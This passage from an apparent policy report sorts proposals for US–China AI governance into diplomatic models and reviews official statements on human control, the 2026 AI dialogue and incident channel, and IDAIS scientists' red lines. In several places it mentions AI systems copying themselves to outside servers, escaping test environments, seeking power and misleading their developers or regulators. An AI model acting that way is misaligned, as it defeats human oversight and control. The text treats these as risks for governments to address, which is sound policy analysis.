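Now suppose that the United States and China apply the rule to everybody. Under this directorate, a French company that wants to train above the threshold must ask a council on which France has no vote. If the company goes ahead without permission, the two governments cut off France's supply of chips. In an open regime, France could join on the same terms as the United States, and an agency would judge French, American and Chinese applications by the same criteria. The agency's members might also cut off chips to a violator, so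 the penalty alone doesn't distinguish a directorate from an open regime, but whether France can take an equal part in the decision does.

Mutual deterrence needs no agreed rule. Beijing might threaten to sabotage any American data centre that trained a model above 10^26 operations, and Washington might make the same threat against Chinese ones. Companies in both countries would then stay below the threshold, and someone who looked only at their training runs could mistake the result for a condominium. But neither government would have given the other a right to be consulted, and either would cross the threshold once it could protect its data centres.

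To choose between these seven, a reader has to find out who controls the monitoring equipment, because the equipment itself doesn't distinguish them. Koopmanschap and Barten separate an agreement's technical mechanisms from its rules and institutions, and the same mechanisms recur across the proposals they compared. A tamper-proof camera in a data centre can send its pictures to a joint office, to one government or to an agency that any state may join. A remote off-switch also works the same way whoever holds it.

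### How voting rules can disguise a model

A council's list of members can be misleading too. From 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, but Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, note that it could never affect a result under the main voting rule. A decision needed 12 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members cast exactly 11 in favor. That was impossible because each of them had two or four votes, which always added up to an even number.

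*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, proposed a way to measure such effects. The method covers every possible order in which the members of a council could declare their support for a motion, one at a time. In each order, one member's vote completes the number needed to pass the motion. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which that member's vote does this.

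In a two-member body where both must agree, the second vote always decides. The United States votes second in one of the two possible orders and China in the other, so each has an index of 1/2. In a seven-member council that requires unanimity, the last vote decides. Each member votes last in 1/7 of the possible orders, so each has an index of 1/7.

Suppose instead that the council of seven needs four votes, which must include those of both the United States and China. One of the other five members, say Japan, decides only when it votes fourth and the three votes before it are those of the United States, China and one more member. That extra member can be any of four. The three early voters can come in 3! = 6 orders, and so can the three who vote after Japan. Seven members can vote in 7! = 5,040 orders, so Japan's index is

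(4 × 3! × 3!) / 7! = 144 / 5,040 = 1/35.

The five ordinary members each have 1/35 of the voting power, or 1/7 together. The United States and China split the remaining 6/7 equally, so each has 3/7, fifteen times Japan's share. By the same method, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have about 98% of its voting power.

The index doesn't measure how easily a council can decide anything. Coleman (1968) measured that separately in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*. He found that the Security Council's original rules had almost immobilised it, and that adding members later reduced its power to act further. A simple version of his measure is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a motion. The table applies both measures to the approval of a training run.

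| Voting rule | Index of the US and of China | Index of each other member | Combinations of votes that approve a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, both must agree | 1/2 | – | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Seven members, unanimity | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1 of 128 (0.8%) |
| Seven members, any four votes | 1/7 | 1/7 | 64 of 128 (50%) |
| Seven members, four votes including the US and China | 3/7 | 1/35 | 26 of 128 (20%) |

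The council in the last row has seven members but works much like a condominium of two. A run needs the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, but of only two of the other five members. Those five still have some power, since any four of them can block a run by refusing together. If the council's decisions also bind states without a seat, it acts as a directorate over those states.

The two middle rows have the same index but very different political effects. Under unanimity, the United States can never lose a vote on whether another country's company may train a model, whereas under a simple majority four other members could approve a Chinese run against its wishes. The 0.8% figure is not a forecast, because governments do not vote by tossing coins. But a council in which each of seven members can refuse would probably approve little, so its threshold would come close to a ban. The effect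 reverses if every run may proceed unless the council forbids it, because any member could then veto a prohibition and protect the company. The index is the same in both cases, so a reader also needs to check what happens when the council cannot agree.

More fundamentally, Felsenthal and Machover object that the Shapley–Shubik index estimates a voter's share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, an idea they doubt is coherent. Permission to train a model is hardly a prize of that kind. They prefer a measure that the British scientist Lionel Penrose published in 1946, the chance that a member's vote changes the result when everyone votes at random. In the council with two vetoes, that chance is 26 in 64 for the United States and 4 in 64 for Japan, a ratio of 6.5 to 1, compared with 15 to 1 on the Shapley–Shubik index. Both measures show the same imbalance, so the conclusion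 holds under either, although the exact fractions depend on the measure.

Neither measure is much use for informal consultation, where nobody votes. Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, observes that many international bodies never vote or are almost always unanimous, so models of majority voting are a poor guide to who has influence. World trade talks run by consensus, which formally gives every member an equal power to object. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) describes how strong states use outside power to influence such talks, "invisibly weighting the process". A government that controlled the supply of chips could get its way in an AI forum the same way. Useful evidence of influence in such a forum is who writes the first draft and what a state would lose by walking out.

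### Rules for hard cases

Many texts leave at least one of the three questions open. It is safest to assume the weakest arrangement the words support and to note the gap. A text that says "large training runs should require approval" without naming an approver implies parallel restraint at most, because each government could appoint its own. A proposal without penalties could still describe a concert, since the European one worked without codified penalties, but the omission counts against a directorate, whose members must be able to enforce their decisions. If a text never mentions third states, readers should not assume it claims authority over them.

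A gap can be deliberate, though. Stone reports a finding by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos that treaties often lack enforcement clauses because powerful states prefer to punish violators informally. Marcoux and Urpelainen, other contributors to the same collection, found that influential states accept some written penalties because they do not expect anyone to use them. "Unspecified" is therefore a more accurate entry than "none", and when a proposal does include a written penalty, it still helps to check who could actually impose it.

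Other plans begin with two states and admit more later. These need to be labelled twice, once at the founding and again when new members join, and the terms of entry decide whether the label changes. If any state can join by accepting the same duties, and gets the same vote as the founders, the plan leads to an open regime. A promise to admit others "when conditions allow" lets the founders set the conditions. The executive council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, starts with the United States and China and leaves its later membership to negotiation. Newcomers may also get a seat without a veto, as in the council of seven above, in which case the founders keep most of the control.

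When a text mixes models, the reader should apply the test to each part separately. Scher and colleagues, for example, include both a joint veto over training runs and a ban on selling chips to outsiders. These are different powers over different people, and an average of the two would describe neither. If a summary has room for only one label, the label should describe the part that decides whether a training run may happen. A joint veto is still a condominium if the proposal adds an annual scientific conference, and a two-member council does not become an open regime because the preamble mentions the common good of humanity.

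### Objections to classifying at all

The great powers of 1815 commanded their own armies, whereas private companies build most frontier AI, so it may seem odd to sort proposals for governing those companies by diplomatic models from that era. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a related doubt. It finds no current path to a global system for overseeing advanced AI, partly because such control would conflict with every country's sovereignty, and favours focusing American efforts at home.

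The models describe who has authority over a thing, which may not be whoever makes it. Private firms manufacture most of the world's chemicals, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty between states, and the United States passed a law in 1998 to make American firms comply with it. The models' age doesn't rule them out either. Humphreys designed his ideal type of a concert so that a modern case could differ from the original in many ways. But he expects concerts to stay within the field of security, so he regards the G7 as a club rather than a concert. By his standard, a US–China agreement on AI-assisted attacks would come closer to a concert than one on product standards.

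The objection about companies is stronger for enforcement. A government can promise only what it can make its companies do, and it may not know what they are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. An American company might also train its model in a data centre in the Gulf, where a rule limited to American territory would not cover it. The enforcement question should therefore cover which companies have to obey and under whose law. If the leading laboratories agreed among themselves to slow down, without any government, none of the seven arrangements would describe the result.

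Texts also differ from practice, probably in a predictable direction. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone argues that formal rules generally protect the weak, while informal methods exist mainly to serve powerful states. His later article describes a bargain in which weaker members get more formal control than their strength would justify, and powerful ones take over when their vital interests are at stake. If he is right, a classification based on texts will tend to understate how far Washington and Beijing would dominate. Mareike Kleine, another contributor to the collection he introduced, disagrees and traces informal lawmaking in the European Union mostly to governments' need to accommodate each other's domestic politics. A proposal that nobody has adopted has no practice to examine, so the label can describe only what would happen if the parties did as they had written. Once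 an arrangement is running, what they do should count for more than the text.

Some people would prefer other words altogether, and "hegemony", the dominance of a single state, is a serious candidate given how far the United States leads in chips. If an arrangement would still work without China's consent, hegemony is the better word, and Humphreys excludes such cases from his definition of a concert. The American-led partnership of allies and companies discussed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* is one such case.

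"Spheres of influence" would be the right term if Washington approved training runs in its allies' territory, Beijing did so among its own partners, and neither interfered with the other. Each small state would answer to only one power, and the two powers would never make decisions about it together, though it might find this hard to distinguish from a directorate. None of the seven arrangements covers this case, so such a proposal should keep its own name.

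The case for "overlapping institutions" is harder to answer, because the three questions apply to one arrangement at a time and cannot show how several would work together. An American company that sells a large model in Europe already has to satisfy the EU's AI Act as well as any rules at home, and a US–China agreement would add another set of rules. If Washington and Beijing could take each dispute to whichever institution suited them, a handful of weak institutions might give them more control over other countries than any single one would appear to allow.

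## Government statements on human control, the AI dialogue and the incident channel

The official record of US–China cooperation on AI is short. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, under Donald Trump, the two governments began a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. By one American account, they also extended the idea of human control to all major military operations. Most of these commitments are a sentence or two long, so much of their meaning depends on the exact wording and on which government published it.

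### The 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons

Biden met Xi in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, two months before leaving office. According to the White House (2024) readout, the leaders agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The Chinese readout recorded the affirmation in closely matching language, although the two leaders disagreed on other subjects at the meeting. Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks and China's support for Russia's arms industry. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reported that Xi used his opening remarks to criticise American export controls. Given these disagreements, officials from the two governments almost certainly negotiated the matching language beforehand.

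Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the agreement was an important first step for two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk, but did not present it as the answer to an immediate danger. Beijing had never made such a statement before.

The United States had already made a broader commitment. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That wording covers the people who supply the information and the people who carry out the order. The text that China accepted in Lima two years later mentions only the decision itself. The United States did not give up its broader promise by agreeing to the narrower text.

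### What "the decision" leaves out

The affirmation covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but AI could shape much of what happens before and after that decision.

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a leader who learned of an attack would have only minutes to respond. Suppose an AI system that sorts satellite and radar signals wrongly reports a large attack. If the leader believes the report and orders retaliation, a human has made the decision, as the affirmation requires.

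Something similar nearly happened without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his job was to inform those who did. The 2022 commitment would therefore keep a human in that role, whereas the 2024 affirmation would let a government automate it.

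AI advice on targeting can weaken human control in a subtler way. Military planners prepare options for a leader in advance, and software could write or rank them in a crisis. A president who picks one of three options from a model doesn't control which options are offered, and they may not include waiting for better information. People under time pressure also tend to accept a machine's recommendation, so human approval can become a formality.

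The affirmation also does not specify which human decides, or when. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to act before anything was launched. If a government removed those officers and had its leader switch the system on during a crisis, it could argue that a human had made the decision by switching it on.

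Nobody outside a country's command system can check whether humans are in control. An inspector could count missiles but could not easily tell whether an officer was exercising judgement or automatically following a computer's prompt. The US and Chinese governments proposed no verification in 2024.

Still, there were good reasons to keep the wording narrow. Both militaries probably want to use AI to analyse sensor data, and a promise about early warning would have required each to reveal how its system works. *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), a commentary from the Washington research institute CNAS seven months before Lima, had suggested that agreements on human control of nuclear weapons could begin a norm. A norm can start with one sentence that both sides can easily accept, and other governments can later press them to extend it.

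In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution by a large majority on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which include early warning as well as the order to fire. The resolution called for these systems to stay under human control. The United States was one of the few states to vote against it, and China did not vote in favour.

A vote against a resolution is weak evidence about policy, because a government may object to the forum, the drafters or a single clause. The American vote did not withdraw the 2022 or 2024 commitment. But it suggests that Washington and Beijing were more willing to make a narrow promise alongside each other than to accept a broader one proposed by states without nuclear weapons.

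### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters quotes him in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent described the commitment in three ways that are not equivalent. He first said humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Finally, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

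A commander might send a hundred drones against an air base and let them choose their own targets once they arrive. This would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human launched the operation. It would violate the first, because the drones would make military decisions with no human involved. Whether it would satisfy the second depends on whether each strike counts as a major action or only the whole attack does, and Bessent did not define "major".

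"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024. An officer who receives notice of what the system is about to do, but has no time to stop it, is arguably involved. The Shenzhen understanding is much wider in scope than the Lima affirmation, though, since most military operations have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. American policy already went some way towards it. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

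Beijing's published account does not confirm Bessent's version. In Xinhua's English summary, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His statement is about AI in general and does not mention weapons or military decisions.

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer Chinese version published on the Chinese military's news site, contains the same sentence from Xi. It also records what the two sides agreed on, mainly a plan of action for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Military AI is not among the results. Neither Chinese account contradicts Bessent, and Xi's phrase is broad enough to include what Bessent described, but neither mentions that the leaders discussed weapons.

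Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The evidence for it so far is one official's description on television, and that official's department does not run the armed forces. The 2024 affirmation is better supported because each government included it in its own summary.

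### The official dialogue from 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have started a dialogue on AI more than once. Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to form a working group, but by the following April the two governments had made little progress in defining it, according to CNAS.

The United States and China held one meeting of their AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026), describes it as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The two countries still co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI that year.

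The Chinese readout of Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan in October 2025 listed AI, infectious diseases and money laundering among promising areas for cooperation. The leaders did not announce any talks on AI.

In MacCarthy and Schonander's account, the turning point came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems, but none was Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request. Beijing now had reason to worry about a model it could not examine, while Washington worried about what would happen when criminals or terrorists got a similar one.

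After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent spoke of setting up "a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state groups. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an "intergovernmental dialogue", a broader and vaguer description.

In July, MacCarthy thought the talks might begin within days, just before an AI conference in Shanghai (*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, 2026). They seem to have begun only on September 20, in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke for the Americans (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The officials had met to discuss trade, and AI was an additional subject. China's commerce ministry later called the AI discussion the first AI dialogue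 under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments gave the dialogue two names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's statement, which differ in a few places.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
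|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

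Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence." Researchers have long used the term only for systems that far exceed human ability. The Chinese text cannot be read that way, but if a later American official read the fact sheet in the researchers' sense, the incident channel would cover almost nothing that exists today.

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a Chinese news report, China's foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American wording, and the State Council went on writing "AI". The Chinese account of Shenzhen two months later uses "super intelligence" only in Trump's remarks. The disagreement over a name is minor, but the White House reported an agreement with Xi that Beijing's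 own texts did not confirm. It is therefore sensible to wait for a Chinese statement before treating Bessent's account of the military understanding as settled.

The Chinese government welcomed the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). It was less forthcoming about arrangements. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on October 8 when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

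Bessent said in a New York speech on November 10 that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On November 24, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting by early December. The leaders touched on AI in Shenzhen, and Washington could count that as the "exchange" by November that the American wording refers to. The Chinese wording, "the next round" in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), suggests a separate session of officials. If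 officials held no such session, the dialogue missed its only deadline.

### What is known about the incident channel

Bessent has said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident. Very little is publicly known about how the channel would work. When the two governments announced it, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not explained which incidents would be serious enough to trigger an alert, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

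At least some people on the Chinese side want firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. According to the article, the two sides had little time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. It proposes that they define a major risk, settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and decide what should follow if one side fails to report. Such a consequence would be the first penalty of any kind in the official record, but the article suggests what Beijing might ask for, not what the two governments have accepted.

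Several newspapers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, on which each side wrote in its own language. The agreement listed no events that would oblige either government to use it. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an attack on their allies.

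The United States and the Soviet Union could already send each other messages, but the agreement they signed in September 1971 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war required them to do so in certain cases.

| | 1963 hotline | 1971 accidents agreement | 2026 incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | In an emergency, as either government sees fit | After an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon; when warning systems detect unidentified objects or interference; before some missile launches | After "AI incidents", which the public texts do not define |
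| Duty to report | None | Yes, at once if an incident or warning could create a risk of nuclear war | Unspecified |
| Who handles messages | Operators at permanent terminals, for the heads of government | Mainly the hotline | Unspecified |
| What follows | Unspecified | The owner of the weapon tries to make it harmless or destroy it | Unspecified |

The September texts describe something like the hotline, limited to one subject. If so, the missing list of triggers matters less, since the hotline was useful without one. Bessent's talk of alerting each other to serious incidents sounds more like the 1971 agreement. A list is essential for that kind of agreement, because without one each government could avoid its duty to report by deciding afterwards that an incident was not serious.

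A duty to report would also be harder to write for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. The 1971 agreement covered incidents involving weapons that the American and Soviet governments controlled themselves. An AI incident would probably begin inside a company, which might take days to understand it and might prefer to keep quiet. An American law or contract would have to require the company to tell the US government before that government could warn China.

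An incident might also be hard to recognise. An accidental nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but if a model copies itself to an outside server, it isn't obvious whether the cause was an accident, a careless instruction or a theft. When the open-weight Chinese model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, nothing had malfunctioned. Beijing could reasonably say that there was no incident to report, while an American official might think the channel was meant for exactly such cases.

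A warning can also give away secrets. An American message that a new model had escaped its test environment would reveal to Beijing that the model existed and could escape. A government that fears theft may wait until it has fixed the problem, when the warning is of little use. Under the 1971 agreement, each side had a strong reason to speak quickly, because the other might mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. That reason also applies if an AI system starts attacking Chinese power stations, but much less if it only escapes a laboratory.

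An incident channel also works only if someone answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two militaries had had a telephone link for fifteen years. Separately from the AI channel, both governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The public texts do not specify whether an officer should use the AI channel or the military line if an autonomous weapon misfires in the South China Sea.

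The channel does not include third states, even though a model that escaped from a laboratory in California might end up on servers in Singapore. A precedent for including them is the nuclear accident convention that governments adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. Any state may join it, and a member that has a serious reactor accident must notify the states it could affect. The United States and China could later open the AI channel to other states in a similar way.

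### Which model the statements fit

None of the official statements creates a condominium, a concert or a directorate. The table applies the three questions to each of them.

| Statement | Who decides | What happens to a violator | What third states may do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–British–French commitment, 2022 | Each state alone | No agreed penalty | As they like | Parallel restraint |
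| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | Each state alone | No agreed penalty | As they like | Parallel restraint |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Each state alone, after an exchange of views | No agreed penalty | As they like, but they have no seat | Consultation |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Each state decides what to report, as far as the texts show | Unspecified | As they like, but they receive no warnings | Consultation |
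| Shenzhen understanding, 2026, as Bessent describes it | Each state alone | No agreed penalty | As they like | Parallel restraint, if Beijing confirms it |

The two governments agreed on the wording of the 2024 affirmation, but it did not create a joint decision rule. In MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, the two sides negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement", and neither made its policy depend on the other's. Each kept humans in control for its own reasons. The United States could change its nuclear procedures without asking Beijing.

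The best evidence for calling the relationship a concert is the leaders' meetings rather than the texts. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and a fourth meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Great powers in a concert consult regularly, and few pairs of rivals have had four leaders' meetings in one year. According to 杨 and 王, Trump also said in Shenzhen that two such strong countries should together lead and promote world peace and stability, which sounds like a directorate.

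But a concert also requires its members to decide by consensus and restrain themselves accordingly, and on AI there is no sign of either. The leaders have not agreed on a threshold, a test or a list of forbidden uses. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. These are the views of a government that wants to exchange warnings with a rival while still trying to beat it. The remark about leading the world was not accompanied by any rule, and no third state has received an order.

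### Should the talks become a negotiation?

MacCarthy and Schonander think consultation is the right level for now. They want specialists from both governments to meet often and share what they know about a few technical risks, namely attacks on computer systems, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to mean that neither government should test its models, or hold them back, only because the other has promised to do the same.

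Their main argument is that red lines and limits on release might come eventually, but only after a long period of building trust. They also think bargaining would ruin the talks. If Washington used the dialogue to press China to restrict its open-weight models, Beijing would see an attempt to hold back its AI industry in the name of safety. If Beijing asked for better chips in return for safety measures, Congress would object. They therefore want to keep export controls, open-weight models and access to American models out of any bargaining, although they would welcome joint technical work on making open-weight models more secure.

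Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest constraints on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo does not expect arms control but thinks the talks could produce a crisis-management mechanism, with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Triolo's mechanism would be a concert if the two governments set these red lines by consensus, reviewed them at regular meetings and enforced them at home. McGuire's agreements could also become a concert, though a single exchange of promises would be closer to parallel restraint.

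Whether a restraint requires an agreement depends largely on whether it is worth having when the other side does not share it. A country that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons lowers its own risk of starting a war by mistake, whatever its rival does. In the Prisoners' Dilemma notation used earlier to explain the Concert of Europe, R is then greater than T, and S is greater than P, so each side does best by restraining itself. Parallel restraint is then enough, without promises or verification.

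Slowing the release of models is different, because a company that spends an extra month on safety tests while its competitor does not will fall behind. The American lead over China is three to nine months, so one month is between a ninth and a third of it. If that loss outweighs the safety gained, T is greater than R again. Each side would then want assurance that the other was testing too, which an exchange of best practices can't provide. MacCarthy and Schonander are right about the restraints that each country would choose anyway, but their approach has less to offer on restraints that would put a country at a disadvantage, where McGuire's case for a bargain is stronger.

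Even nuclear restraint may not stay easy. A government that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might decide that automatic retaliation was safer than relying on people who might be killed before they could respond. The Soviet Union moved in that direction with its Perimeter system. Parallel promises would be under the most strain in such a crisis, and neither side could check whether the other had kept its promise.

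So far the governments have followed only part of the Brookings advice. The talks remain an exchange of views, but they began inside a trade negotiation, with the Treasury Secretary and a vice-premier in charge. McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the dialogue should not cover export controls. Yet the officials who discussed AI in New York also discussed tariffs, and when Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on television, he then discussed which Nvidia chips China could buy. Nobody has reported a trade of chips for safety measures, but keeping the subjects apart will be difficult if the same few people handle both.

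Testing before release is the most likely subject for the next step. Bessent mentioned it in his November speech, and the Caixin article proposed discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. MacCarthy goes further in his own essay than he does with Schonander. He wants the dialogue to begin with information sharing and lead towards a system in which authorised auditors test every model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Under his proposal, American websites and cloud companies could host a foreign open-weight model only if it had an American safety certificate, and China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

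Such a system could amount to parallel restraint, a concert or a condominium, depending on which releases a failed test could block. If a failure in either country kept a model off both markets, Washington and Beijing could each veto releases by the other's companies. That would be a condominium over model releases, which neither government has suggested.

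## Statements from unofficial US–China dialogues

American and Chinese experts had been meeting to discuss military AI for more than four years when their governments held their first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. The texts these experts have published go much further than anything the two governments have agreed. Some propose registering every powerful model, shutting down systems that cross a red line, and closing foreign markets to countries with weak rules. The experts disagree about who should act. Computer scientists have mostly addressed all governments, while foreign-policy specialists tend to write about the duty of Washington and Beijing.

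### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced five statements since October 2023. Four computer scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nineteen people signed the first statement after meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

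The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to require developers to register every model above a certain level of ability, including copies and derivatives of open-source models. Developers would have to show "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross red lines. A system that crossed one, and all its copies, would be subject to "immediate termination".

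They addressed governments around the world, "especially of leading AI nations", and asked for an "international coordination process" without describing it. This amounts to parallel restraint, in which each government regulates its own developers and nobody can overrule it. Meeting the demand to shut down all copies would require more, since even Washington and Beijing together could not remove a model that people in dozens of countries had downloaded.

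A larger group met in Beijing in March 2024 and specified the red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
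- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

A regulator would have to define words such as "unduly" and "substantially" in testable terms. The first line is also less strict than it appears, because a laboratory could still use AI to build a more capable successor as long as people approved and took part.

The Beijing group also proposed that countries lose "access to global markets" unless their regulations met global standards, "as determined by an international audit". If the auditors found that France did not register its largest training runs, for example, other states would bar French companies from selling them AI systems until France changed its law. The signatories wanted "multilateral institutions", so France would presumably help to write the standards, and the regime would be open. But they did not specify who would write the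 standards or choose the auditors. If the United States and China did both, the penalty would make the arrangement a directorate.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from its September 2024 meeting in Venice, proposed "an international body" where national AI safety authorities would agree on minimum measures, such as registration and tripwires. A tripwire, or early-warning threshold, is a level of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below it would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the system is safe. A state could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued.

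The Venice signatories kept market access as a possible penalty and wanted states to enforce the rules on one another. They also called for research into verification through audits, software records and mechanisms on chips, so that states could eventually check each other's declarations of large training runs. Their proposal is the clearest example of an open regime in the series, since every state could take part through its own safety authority. In the longer term, they wanted a regime able to "prevent the development" of models that could cause a global catastrophe. They did not say which states would have to agree that a model was that dangerous.

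In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive their developers. The signatories declared that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, noted that earlier statements had placed most of the risks in the future. The organisers' summary, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, describes "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification, but mentions no penalty.

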